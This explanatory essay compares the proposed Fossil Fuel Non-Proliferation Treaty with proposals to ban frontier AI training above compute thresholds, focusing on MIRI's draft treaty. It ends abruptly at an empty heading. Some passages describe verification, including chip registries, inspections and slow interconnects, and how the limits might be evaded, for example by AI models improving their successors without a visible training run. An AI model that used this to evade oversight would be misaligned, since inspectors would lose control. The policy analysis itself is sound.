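# The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty as a Model for Limiting Frontier AI

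## Limiting production instead of use: the idea and the argument for applying it to AI

The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty (Fossil Fuel Treaty) is a proposed international agreement under which states would stop opening new coal, oil and gas production, wind down existing production, and help poorer producers through the change. No text is under negotiation yet. Civil society groups began campaigning for the treaty in 2020. Vanuatu and Tuvalu were the first national governments to back it, and others have since joined them. Most climate policy tries to reduce the burning of fuel, whereas the Fossil Fuel Treaty would limit extraction and leave energy use to other agreements.

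Some researchers and campaigners want something similar for artificial intelligence. They want to limit frontier scaling, which means building models more capable than any existing one, chiefly by using more computing power to train them. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general models at a given date. Most of these people would let the public keep using existing models. This appears to be the same division that the climate campaigners make between new production and present use.

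### Supply-side and demand-side policy

Demand-side climate policy gives people a reason to burn less fossil fuel. Under a carbon tax, for example, the operator of a coal-fired power station pays for every tonne of carbon dioxide the station emits. Supply-side policy acts earlier, on exploration, extraction and transport. Piggot, Erickson and colleagues (2017) list Costa Rica's moratorium on oil exploration and extraction among the early cases in *Addressing fossil fuel production under the UNFCCC* (the UN's climate convention). The moratorium keeps any oil under the country in the ground without taxing drivers or restricting their fuel use.

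Fossil fuels must be extracted before they can be burnt, so limiting either extraction or use could work in principle. Asheim and colleagues (2019) point out in *The case for a supply-side climate treaty* that regulating one of the two could be enough if the rules covered all the carbon extracted or all the carbon burnt. In practice no set of rules covers everything, so it matters where the gaps are.

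Many supply-side measures apply only to new licences, mines and fields, and leave existing ones running. Ending expansion is the Fossil Fuel Treaty's first demand.

### Why the Paris Agreement names no fuel

The Paris Agreement of 2015, the main climate treaty in force, works on the demand side. It aims to keep warming "well below 2 °C", with efforts towards 1.5 °C, and to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century. Under Article 4, each government writes its own pledge every five years and chooses its own domestic measures to meet it. Emissions count in the country where the fuel is burned, so a government can meet its pledge without limiting its coal exports.

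Within a week of the Paris Agreement's adoption, Lazarus and van Asselt (2015) pointed out in *Fossil fuel supply 'a crucial omission' from Paris climate deal* that it does not contain the word "fossil". They attributed this partly to habit, because governments had always treated the UN climate convention as an environmental agreement and considered energy too close to their national interests to include.

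Joanna Depledge, who studies the climate talks at Cambridge, gives a harsher account in Changemakr Asia's *How fossil fuels went from sidelines to headlines in climate talks*. In her view, the oil producers' cartel OPEC, particularly Saudi Arabia, and the United States actively kept fossil fuels out of the talks and preferred to discuss emissions in general. But she adds that few others questioned this for a long time, because the "comprehensive approach" was well regarded and most governments dislike international rules on what they do in particular sectors. The two accounts are largely compatible, since other governments had their own reasons not to challenge the producers.

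In December 2023, at the COP28 conference in Dubai, nearly every country agreed to "transition away from fossil fuels", the first such agreement in 28 years of talks according to Carbon Brief's *COP28* (2023). In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty Initiative calls the Dubai text full of loopholes and notes that it is not binding.

### The case for limiting supply

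Green and Denniss, cited by Piggot and colleagues, argued that a government acting on supply and demand together cuts "with both arms of the scissors". Denniss sits on the steering committee of the treaty campaign. They argued that policymakers had neglected supply limits, a useful tool that governments readily use against tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol, but did not claim that such limits are better than carbon taxes overall.

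The economic argument for limiting fossil fuel production starts with measurement. To run a carbon tax, a state must measure emissions at hundreds or thousands of installations whose owners know much more about them than inspectors do, and small emitters usually escape the tax. Mines and wells are fewer and larger, and their owners already measure their output because they pay royalties on it. Limiting production also affects every later buyer by raising the price.

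Sunk costs are another reason to limit production. Before a coal mine opens, its investors need a price that will cover both building the mine and digging the coal. Once the construction money is spent, it makes sense to keep selling at any price that covers the cost of digging the next tonne. Bankruptcy does not change this, because a new owner faces the same calculation. So a carbon tax that would have prevented the mine may be far too low to close it, and refusing permission beforehand is much cheaper than closing it later.

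The political argument is more speculative. Voters place little value on cutting carbon dioxide for its own sake, because the benefit is distant and spread over the whole world, but they do connect coal with dirty air and damage close to home. Green and Denniss also suppose that people expect a limit on production to hurt the companies and a carbon tax to raise their own electricity bills. They call this a hypothesis and ask for research to test it. Their evidence is circumstantial, mainly that taxes on extraction have fairly high support even in North American states and provinces that dislike taxes. Whatever voters think, a ban on new mines spares the owners of existing ones, some of whom might even welcome it. And since outsiders can easily check whether a mine has opened, governments can trust each other's promises and build on them.

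Asheim and his co-authors, nine Norwegian economists, consider the effects across countries. When countries with strict climate policy burn less oil, the world price falls and countries without such a policy burn more. If the strict countries also produce less oil, the price falls less, and so consumption elsewhere rises less. Investors then expect a higher oil price, which makes clean technology more profitable everywhere, including in countries with no climate policy.

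They also describe a treaty among producers as insurance. If the Paris Agreement works, demand and prices fall, and the deposits that producers promised to leave alone would not have been worth extracting, so the promise costs them almost nothing. If the agreement fails, the promise costs them money but also prevents a good deal of warming. In their summary for Atlas of Science, *Strengthening the Paris Agreement by supply-side climate policies*, they judge that the benefits in the second case are probably much greater than the costs.

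Lastly, producers might agree to limits because, although they would lose income from the fuel they left in the ground, they would sell the rest at a higher price. Asheim told the University of Oslo, in *A producer treaty should complement the Paris Agreement*, that this could make it easier to get help from countries that have pledged little so far. The group suggests that rich producers start by announcing moratoria on exploration in areas such as the Arctic and then invite others to make their own pledges.

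These two arguments are in some tension. Most of what Asheim's group promises comes from higher fuel prices, while the popularity that Green and Denniss hope for depends on voters not expecting to pay more. That can last while the limits are loose or the fuel is exported. Once the limits restrict supply, somebody will notice the higher price, and Asheim's group itself expects resistance from countries that import fuel.

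### How developers build and run a frontier model

Frontier AI depends on computing power from specialised chips, usually called GPUs, which do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A few factories make nearly all of the best chips, and they rely on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes this supply chain to argue that governments could still control it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to that end.

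To train a new model, a developer links many of these chips together for a training run. Barnett gives figures of 10,000 or 100,000. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, software has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over a vast quantity of writing and computer code. The model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic operations, used in this process. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies. For instance, *Taking control* (2023) proposed a worldwide prohibition above 10²⁴ FLOP, a trillion trillion operations, which it estimated to be around the size of ChatGPT.

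The model from this first run can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers. They also have it attempt tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming problems, and adjust its weights towards whatever worked. This further training uses the same chips and can strengthen abilities that the first run left weak.

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. A single copy needs only a few GPUs, and the weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a consumer drive. The sunk-cost argument about coal mines applies with greater force to AI, because nearly all the cost of the first copy is in training, and another copy costs almost nothing to make and little to run.

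The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear. Reasoning models do better the longer they run on a problem, so a developer can gain some ability by using more computation for inference, without additional training.

### What the advocates of a halt fear

The most extreme worry about AI is human extinction. Barnett and his colleagues at MIRI see that danger in artificial superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at practically every kind of mental work and whose makers cannot give it the goals they intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a plan to delay such a system until somebody can develop it safely.

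Barnett sets the threshold well below superintelligence. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could do catastrophic harm, could substantially help to build a model that does, or could be modified to do either. The second case worries him a great deal because a model able to do AI research could improve its successors through inference alone, without a large training run for inspectors to spot.

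Nobody could take such a model back either. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved files, and a government that deleted its copies could not prove to a rival that it had deleted them all. Developers also cannot tell beforehand what a training run will produce. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compares the situation to driving towards a cliff edge whose position nobody knows.

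Barnett therefore proposes that states ban training above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that makes the threshold easier to evade. Inference on existing models would stay legal, because he judges that none of them is catastrophically dangerous and because a halt that lets people keep the tools they already have is easier to win support for. If existing models are catastrophically dangerous after all, or become so, governments would have to police their use as well.

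### The argument for the transfer

These AI proposals draw mostly on arms control. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Article I of its draft treaty follows Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The nearest thing to an environmental parallel is in a forum post by alexbaxter1, who compares control over AI chips to how governments measured production of CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, under the Montreal Protocol. The fossil fuel campaigners also started from arms control. Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British organisation, traces their idea to a conversation about why there could not be a fossil fuel equivalent of the nuclear treaty.

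None of these writers draws the parallel between the Fossil Fuel Treaty and AI, so the argument below is a reconstruction. The parallel would mainly add a different political route. Barnett expects a halt to begin with the United States and China, the two main producers, who would then bring in their allies. The fossil fuel campaign began with states that produce little or no fossil fuel, and hopes to make expansion disreputable until the large producers give way. Oil is also a closer model than nuclear weapons for a product that millions of people use at work, because it is an ordinary commodity on which nearly everybody depends.

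It takes seven premises to conclude that a campaign of this kind could make frontier scaling illegitimate while ordinary AI use stays accepted.

1. The danger arises at a production step that stands apart from use. For fuels this is the opening of a new mine or field. For AI it is the large training run, and people can go on running finished models while governments forbid new ones.

2. Outsiders can count planned production against a limit. Researchers already add up the coal, oil and gas that governments plan to extract and compare the total with what a climate goal allows; the difference is the production gap. The AI equivalent would set planned training runs against a compute threshold.

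3. Other producers do not replace what one producer gives up. Economists call the share of a cut that reappears elsewhere leakage, and the premise requires it to be small enough for a partial halt to be worth having.

4. Refusal by non-producers comes to bind producers. This would work through stigma, the social disapproval that makes an activity costly to defend or take part in, whether or not it is illegal. The campaign's favourite precedent is the United States, which never signed the Mine Ban Treaty and yet, by the campaign's account, phased out anti-personnel mines.

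5. Governments can share the burden fairly enough for producers to join. Timor-Leste depends heavily on oil and gas revenue and still backs the Fossil Fuel Treaty, on the understanding that richer producers will help to pay for the transition. In AI the burden would fall on the companies and countries at the front, and also on those that had hoped to catch up.

6. Governments have the power and the duty to stop production. They would need legal control over the oil, or over the chips and the companies that train models on them, and an obligation to other countries or to their own citizens that a court or a parliament could hold them to.

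7. Some forum exists in which producers cannot veto. The Fossil Fuel Treaty's backers have said that they may create a new one outside the United Nations. A campaign against frontier scaling would need a place where governments could agree on a text without the consent of Washington or Beijing, and some prospect that the text would still matter there.

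## How the campaign for a fossil fuel treaty began and grew

The governments of small countries called early for international limits on fossil fuel production. In September 2015, three months before the Paris conference, Pacific leaders meeting in Fiji issued the Pacific Islands Development Forum's *Suva Declaration on Climate Change* (2015). It asked for the Paris Agreement to be legally binding and to keep warming below 1.5 °C. It also asked for "a new global dialogue on the implementation of an international moratorium" on expanding fossil fuel extraction, particularly new coal mines. Later accounts often omit the dialogue and say the leaders demanded the moratorium itself.

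These leaders were already familiar with treaties that restrict a harmful product. At the same summit they agreed to seek a phase-out of HFCs, refrigerant gases that heat the climate, under the Montreal Protocol. The Paris Agreement included nothing from their proposed moratorium, but the governments stayed interested. By the Minderoo Foundation's count, eleven Pacific governments belonged to the treaty bloc in 2025, and eight of them had sent delegations to Suva ten years earlier.

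In August 2017, a group of researchers and campaigners issued a declaration in the Lofoten Islands, off northern Norway, calling for a managed decline of fossil fuel production, with wealthy producers going first. Eventually, 744 organisations from 76 countries signed it.

The campaign took its name from a *Guardian* article of 23 October 2018, in which Peter Newell and Andrew Simms, both at the University of Sussex, called for a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty. They defended the comparison with nuclear weapons partly by citing a 1988 conference in Toronto, whose participants had ranked the threat to the climate second only to nuclear war. They noted that fossil fuels still supplied 81% of the world's energy thirty years later, and that forecasters expected demand to grow.

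The campaign opened on 25 September 2020, during New York's Climate Week, with the Canadian environmentalist Tzeporah Berman as chair. For two years it gathered respected supporters, none of whom controlled any oilfields. On 21 April 2021, the day before President Biden held a climate summit for world leaders, 100 Nobel laureates published a letter asking those leaders to keep fossil fuels in the ground. The signatories included the Dalai Lama; Jody Williams, who had won her prize for the campaign against landmines; and Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia. By February 2022 the campaign also had the support of 2,600 academics, 170 members of parliaments and more than 1,300 civil society organisations.

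### From one government to thirty

In June 2022 the campaign held a breakfast for environment ministers and ambassadors at a UN conference in Stockholm. Vanuatu's ambassador, Odo Tevi, led one of the discussions, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative. Three months later Vanuatu became the first state to call for the treaty. The table shows the campaign's growth since then, compiled from the Initiative's *Governments Participating in Discussions on a Fossil Fuel Treaty* and later announcements.

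| Date | Governments joining | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Vanuatu | 1 |
| November 2022 | Tuvalu | 2 |
| March 2023 | Fiji, Niue, Solomon Islands, Tonga | 6 |
| September 2023 | Antigua and Barbuda, Timor-Leste | 8 |
| December 2023 | Colombia, Nauru, Palau, Samoa | 12 |
| May 2024 | Marshall Islands | 13 |
| September 2024 | Micronesia | 14 |
| December 2024 | Bahamas, Pakistan | 16 |
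| November 2025 | Cambodia, after one other earlier in the year | 18 |
| November 2026 | Twelve more over the year, including Ghana, Guatemala, Kenya and Panama | 30 |

The campaign first grew sharply after a three-day meeting in Port Vila, Vanuatu's capital. Vanuatu and Tuvalu invited the Pacific's environment, energy, climate and finance ministers, and six governments issued the Port Vila Call, which asked for a fair transition to a Pacific without fossil fuels and for a fossil fuel treaty.

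Most of the others announced their support at UN gatherings, although the campaign considers the UN climate talks unable to deal with fossil fuels because a single country can block any decision there. The talks bring ministers from nearly every country together each year, and ministers frustrated with the talks are presumably easier to recruit. After COP31 in Antalya ended on 22 November 2026 without adopting its main decision, the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance* used the failure as an argument for the treaty.

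The campaign also appears to do much of the diplomatic work. Its technical team advises the participating governments, most of which have small foreign ministries. In June 2024 it took diplomats from their UN missions to a retreat outside New York to go through the proposal in detail.

About nine in ten members were island states when the group held its first ministerial meeting in May 2024. The bloc is now more varied, but all thirty members are in the Global South, and no European government has joined, nor have the United States and Canada. The Netherlands co-hosted the first conference of the Santa Marta process, a separate series of meetings on leaving fossil fuels behind, and Ireland will co-chair the second, but neither is in the treaty bloc. Colombia, the bloc's largest fossil fuel producer, has withdrawn from the Santa Marta coalition, as PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil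 fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026) reported.

### What a government commits itself to by joining

Joining creates no legal duty, so participating countries need not refuse a drilling licence or close a mine. According to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative, they are "demonstrating their willingness to cooperate" towards an agreement. There is no treaty to sign yet, although Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, described the thirty as having signed one in *Fosil yakıt kullanımını sonlandırmak için uluslararası girişime katılan ülke sayısı 30'a çıktı*.

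Cambodia's announcement at COP30 is fairly typical of what governments say about the treaty. According to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative (2025), Soung Sophorn, a secretary of state, offered to work with other countries on "no new drilling", a managed phase-out and a fair transition. He added that developing countries could not do this without climate finance, technology and help with training. Nepal's agriculture minister attended and expressed solidarity, but Nepal did not join then. It was a member a year later. A government can therefore attend, then observe, then join without changing any policy at home.

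The newest members gave similar reasons, according to Head Topics' *Thirty Nations Unite for Fossil Fuel Treaty at COP31*. Guatemala's environment minister, Edwin Castellanos, said that his country produced about 0.13% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and that drought had cut its river flows by 30 to 35% in 2026. He wanted debt relief and technology from the countries most responsible. Ghana's minister wanted developing countries to have the means to move away from fossil fuels. For governments in this position, the treaty bloc is partly a way of asking for money together. That seems reasonable, but it means the count of thirty is a better guide to how many governments agree on a demand than to how many are ready to stop drilling.

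In 2024 the campaign called its member countries "endorsing nations". It now usually describes them as "participating in discussions", a looser term that may have made joining easier. It also warns that the governments and the campaigners do not speak for each other, so a statement by Berman that expansion must end immediately does not commit Ghana or Pakistan.

### The five phases

The campaign divides its work into five phases, set out in the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *The Bloc of Nations Developing a Fossil Fuel Treaty*.

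1. Campaigners build public support, and experts write the principles and gather evidence.

2. A first group of governments forms, and the campaign seeks backing from UN agencies and regional bodies such as the Pacific Islands Forum.

3. Governments obtain a formal mandate to negotiate, inside or outside the United Nations, and diplomats meet in working groups.

4. Governments negotiate the text in several meetings of some weeks each, over 12 to 24 months, and then ratify it.

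5. Members monitor compliance, partly through a public registry of fossil fuel reserves and production, and bring in more countries.

The campaign is in the second phase and trying to reach the third. Late in 2024 the ministers agreed to explore a mandate from the UN General Assembly or from a separate process of their own, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Growing bloc of countries seeking to negotiate a Fossil Fuel Treaty*. In November 2025 the campaign expected the process leading to negotiations to start at Santa Marta in April 2026. By COP31 it hoped to advance a mandate at the next Santa Marta conference, in July 2027, according to the Initiative's *COP31*. Even if governments agreed on a mandate there and kept to the campaign's timetable, they would finish the text between mid-2028 and mid-2029, and ratification would come after that.

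### How a treaty among the willing might affect the rest

Thirty governments that extract little fuel cannot reduce world production much by themselves. The campaign expects them to reduce it indirectly, by making expansion disreputable. The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty Initiative argues that as more countries join, pressure on the United States, Norway and Saudi Arabia will grow until they have to act. In Dialogue Earth's *COP30 calls for a roadmap to end fossil fuels gain momentum*, the Initiative's director, Alex Rafalowicz, cited the landmine treaty as an inspiration because the governments that wanted that ban gave up on the UN and negotiated separately.

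Some of this already shows in how ministers talk. At the press conference in Antalya, Panama's environment minister, Juan Carlos Navarro, said that an oil mafia was holding everybody hostage and that the hostages had fallen in love with their kidnappers. A few years ago, ministers at climate conferences seldom talked about an industry like this. A government that has said such things in public will find it harder to auction drilling rights.

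The evidence that disapproval restrains countries outside a treaty is weaker. The campaign cites American landmine policy and a pause in US permits for new terminals exporting liquefied natural gas, which it attributes to public pressure. But the campaign itself says this pressure came from Americans worried about their energy bills, and no treaty was involved. The pause began in January 2024, and the next administration ended it a year later. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, so whatever restraint the stigma against mines had produced did not hold once an ally was in serious trouble.

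Fergus Green, who with Denniss made the economic case for limiting supply, explained the mechanism more carefully in *Anti-fossil fuel norms* (2018). These norms are shared standards of acceptable behaviour that prohibit activities connected with fossil fuels, such as opening a coal mine. Green argued that they would spread between states in two ways. Governments may adopt a rule to keep their standing with other governments or because they come to believe in it. Campaigners can also demand that their own politicians adopt a rule that other countries already have, which makes it politically harder to refuse.

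As evidence, Green cited governments that had recently sold their fossil fuel investments, stopped approving new coal mines, or set dates for banning petrol and diesel cars. He also thought the approach suited the Paris Agreement, which relies heavily on reputation for enforcement. His examples show that governments will adopt such prohibitions, but they are weaker evidence of why, since a country may stop approving coal mines because coal is no longer profitable. Green was mainly predicting that the norms would spread, as prohibitions had in human rights and arms control.

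Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) gives a rough way to judge the campaign's progress. It found that a norm rarely spreads rapidly by itself until about a third of all states have adopted it, including some "critical" states, without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. The paper's example is landmines. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and in the middle of that year France and Britain, both producers of mines, joined them. By December more than 120 states were ready to sign.

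Thirty states are about 16% of the UN's members, so the treaty bloc is roughly halfway to a third. It is much further from having the critical states, which for fossil fuels are the large producers. The landmine campaign had won over two important producers by the time its support took off, and perhaps they were part of the reason it did. If so, the fossil fuel campaign has the order backwards when it expects growing numbers to bring in the producers. One case is not enough to settle this, but which states join next will matter more than how many.

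### The campaigns against superintelligence

The AI campaigns are about where the fossil fuel campaign was in early 2022. They have eminent signatories, a one-sentence demand and a group of sympathetic legislators.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind today's AI systems, both signed. So did people with very different politics, including Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. As with Santos and the Nobel letter,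 the best-known political figures who signed had already left office.

ControlAI, another non-profit, lobbies legislators. In June 2026 its founder, Miotti (2026), reported in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada were warning of extinction and calling for binding limits. The fossil fuel campaign had the support of a similar number, 170 parliamentarians, seven months before Vanuatu joined. Miotti describes the limits the lawmakers want as "up to a ban", so some of them may want much less than he does.

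None of the supporters he lists is a government. He describes the American government as having started to worry about AI but not wanting a ban. In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, withheld its Mythos model because it could carry out cyberattacks. The Trump administration then set up voluntary reviews of new models before release and used export controls to bar foreigners from a scaled-back version of Mythos. Measures like these could give other countries a grievance against the frontier states, as climate damage did for the Pacific islands. But that grievance might just as easily lead them to demand access to the models or build their own.

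Pacific governments asked for talks on a moratorium in the Suva Declaration, five years before the treaty campaign existed, and they could point to cyclones, salt in their fresh water and families who had already had to move. The AI campaigns have no comparable declaration behind them, and a government that called for a ban on superintelligence would be asking for protection from something that has not happened yet. But small states that believe the warnings of human extinction have at least as much reason to object to superintelligence as to coal, since extinction would affect them too.

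Miotti wants the United States, rather than a Pacific state, to go first by banning superintelligence at home and then building an agreement with other countries. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to develop superintelligence. Because this plan relies on punishment, while the fossil fuel campaign relies on shame, it needs powerful members from the start. Shame would work only if the large AI companies and their governments came to care what other countries thought.

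At present the companies show little sign of embarrassment. Campaigners want to make the word "superintelligence" shameful, but Miotti quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing it as, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". Altman has also called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A developer embarrassed by the word could drop it and keep training larger models, because the October 2025 statement would prohibit superintelligence but leaves open how much frontier scaling may happen before then. The fossil fuel campaign's demand is harder to sidestep because it opposes new mines and oilfields, whatever their owners call them.

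## The treaty's three pillars and what each would mean for AI

The campaign for the proposed Fossil Fuel Treaty wants states to open no new mines or oilfields, phase out existing production fairly, and support a just transition, meaning help for the people and countries that now depend on fossil fuels. The campaign took this structure of three "pillars" from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *The Global Just Transition Pillar of the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Under the nuclear treaty, most members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

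MIRI modelled its draft AI treaty on the same agreement, so the two proposals are fairly easy to compare. The AI versions of the pillars below are a reconstruction, except for the provisions credited to MIRI.

### What the pillars require

*Principles Consultations Background Paper 3* (2023) called for an immediate end to all new exploration and production of coal, oil and gas. Exploration produces no fuel, but a company that has found oil has a strong reason to lobby for permission to extract it. The paper also argued that stopping now would protect workers, communities and investors, who would otherwise depend on projects with no future. EIA UK (2023), an environmental campaign group, also called for a ban on new infrastructure, presumably including pipelines and export terminals.

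The mines and fields already open contain enough carbon to push warming past the Paris limits, so the treaty would have to phase out existing production as well as end expansion. In a fair phase-out, the countries with the most money and the largest historical emissions would move fastest and help the others. Newell, Van Asselt and Daley's *What could a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty look like?* cites research in which the wealthiest producers would cut oil and gas output by 74% by 2030 and stop by 2034, while the poorest would cut by 14% and stop by 2050. Coal mining would end in 2030 in developed countries and in 2040 elsewhere. The paper was written after the COP27 conference of 2022, and several of the years producers had for the 2030 cuts have since passed.

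The just transition is the vaguest of the three pillars. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative describes it as a rapid move to renewable energy and a more varied economy "so that no worker, community or country is left behind". In practice the other two pillars probably depend on it, because a government that relies on oil revenue is unlikely to give up its oilfields without knowing what will replace the money.

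### Choices for the negotiators

*Treaty Options Papers* (Derler, van Asselt and colleagues, 2026) collects precedents from environmental, trade, human rights and arms control law that governments could choose from in writing the treaty, and recommends none in particular. The Initiative published the papers, and one of the four academics who wrote them, Peter Newell, also co-wrote the article that gave the campaign its name.

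The treaty could restrict extraction alone, or also cover exploration, finance, trade and even consumption. Negotiators would have to decide whether to put obligations on fossil fuel companies directly or only on states. A treaty limited to extraction would be simpler, but it would let banks in member countries go on financing oilfields elsewhere.

The main distinction among commitments is between obligations of conduct and obligations of result. An obligation of conduct requires a state to do something specific, such as refuse every new mining licence. An obligation of result requires it to cut production to a certain level by a certain date but lets it choose how. Possible commitments include prohibitions, production targets, financial targets, taxes, emissions trading and trade measures against countries outside the treaty. States could also set their own production targets, but that would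 repeat the Paris Agreement's approach, which the campaign finds inadequate.

Transparency rules could require companies to disclose information and governments to submit reports, with lighter duties for governments with fewer staff. They could also give the public access to information and a part in decisions. If a state fell behind on compliance, a committee could agree an action plan with it and offer it training. Harsher options would let members suspend its rights under the treaty or impose trade sanctions.

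Newell and colleagues had earlier suggested using both, with financial support so that poorer countries could afford to comply and trade measures to discourage countries from shirking. They also wanted a rule against weakening a commitment once made, and a regular review of whether national efforts were enough in total. The treaty need not settle all of this at the start. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative notes that it could be a short framework agreement, provided that it set up the institutions for a just transition.

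### The fund, debt relief, the club and the registry

A Global Transition Fund would pay for renewable energy and new industries in countries that gave up production. Newell and his co-authors suggested financing it with a tax, for example on fossil fuel profits, or with redirected fossil fuel subsidies. Governments would still have to agree on who paid in and who received the money, as they did for the Green Climate Fund.

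Debt relief deals with a narrower problem. A government that has borrowed in dollars needs dollars to repay, and for an oil producer the obvious way to earn them is to drill. A debt facility would let such a government renegotiate or cancel some of its debt in return for leaving the oil in the ground. In 2025 the campaign published a paper on debt and the treaty by Jwala Rambarran and Amiera Sawas, listed in the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Research & Publications*. Lenders would have to agree to any such facility, however, and many of them are private or belong to countries outside the treaty bloc. The campaign concedes in the Initiative's *Values and Ideals for a Fossil Fuel Treaty* that the treaty could not reform the international financial system alone.

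The UNFCCC's *Plan to coordinate efforts to end expansion of fossil fuels*, which the campaign hosts, lists the buyers-sellers club among its incentives, alongside debt renegotiation and preferential trade. Producers in the club would stop issuing licences. In exchange, importing members would buy the producers' remaining output on good terms, perhaps under long contracts with volumes that fell as the importers moved to renewable energy. The producers would get a predictable income, and the importers would get a dependable supply while they still needed it.

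The last instrument is a registry in which members would report how much fossil fuel they produced each year, how much they planned to produce, which projects were under development and how much public support these received. The treaty could build on the existing Global Registry of Fossil Fuels. The registry would also be used to compare national plans with a climate limit.

### MIRI's draft AI treaty

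The fullest AI counterpart is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Each member would commit not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to stop everyone in its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that capability, so the draft creates a legal presumption that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they were doing.

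The limits on training depend on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might have a cluster of that size. Members would register each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips and, where possible, their serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as companies already use computing power they rent from cloud providers.

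MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. The declarations would therefore be most reliable for the largest data centres, which matter most.

Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could use tamper-proof cameras and measurements of electricity use, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it matched the operator's description. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could also require slow cables that would let a cluster run models but not train large ones. If they could not verify what a facility was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

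Members with suspicions could request an inspection at 24 hours' notice, but the Executive Council would have to approve it unanimously. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The two countries would also use their own intelligence services for verification, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

Only members could own large clusters, and they would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. MIRI also considers barring outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. If credible evidence showed that any country, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A member wishing to leave would have to give a year's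 notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

Sanctions against outsiders are also an option for the Fossil Fuel Treaty, but none of the penalties in its options papers involves force. The treaties differ on this because they address different dangers. One country's new oilfield adds a little to global warming, and other countries can compensate by producing less. MIRI believes that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so its draft can't allow exceptions. This also makes the draft a poor fit for a campaign led by small states, because they would have to submit to inspection and the Council could amend the treaty without their consent.

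### The pillars in AI terms

The table pairs the fossil fuel measures with their nearest AI equivalents. MIRI did not derive its provisions from fossil fuel policy, so each pairing is a reconstruction.

| Fossil fuel measure | Nearest AI measure | Origin of the AI measure |
|---|---|---|
| No new mines or fields | No training runs above a compute threshold | MIRI |
| No exploration | No research into stronger or cheaper general models | MIRI |
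| Registry of reserves and production | Register of large chip clusters | MIRI |
| Phase-out of existing production | Withdrawal of particular models, or no replacement of old chips | Reconstruction |
| Transition fund | Computing power for poorer countries | Reconstruction |
| Debt facility | Relief for those who borrowed to build data centres | Reconstruction |
| Buyers-sellers club | Purchases only from developers under a limit | Reconstruction |

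Ending expansion is the easiest pillar to apply to AI. Even the ban on exploration has an equivalent, which is a limit on research into getting the same ability from less computing power. AI researchers keep finding ways to do this, and without such a limit inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. MIRI admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and its draft would still allow work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. Still, banning a line of research is a much larger intrusion than refusing permission to drill, and an AI campaign that sought such a ban would probably lose the support of many academics.

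The draft relies on obligations of conduct because developers cannot predict a model's abilities well enough to promise a result. Fossil fuel negotiators can also choose obligations of result, because a government can forecast a mine's output reasonably well.

### Whether to phase out existing models

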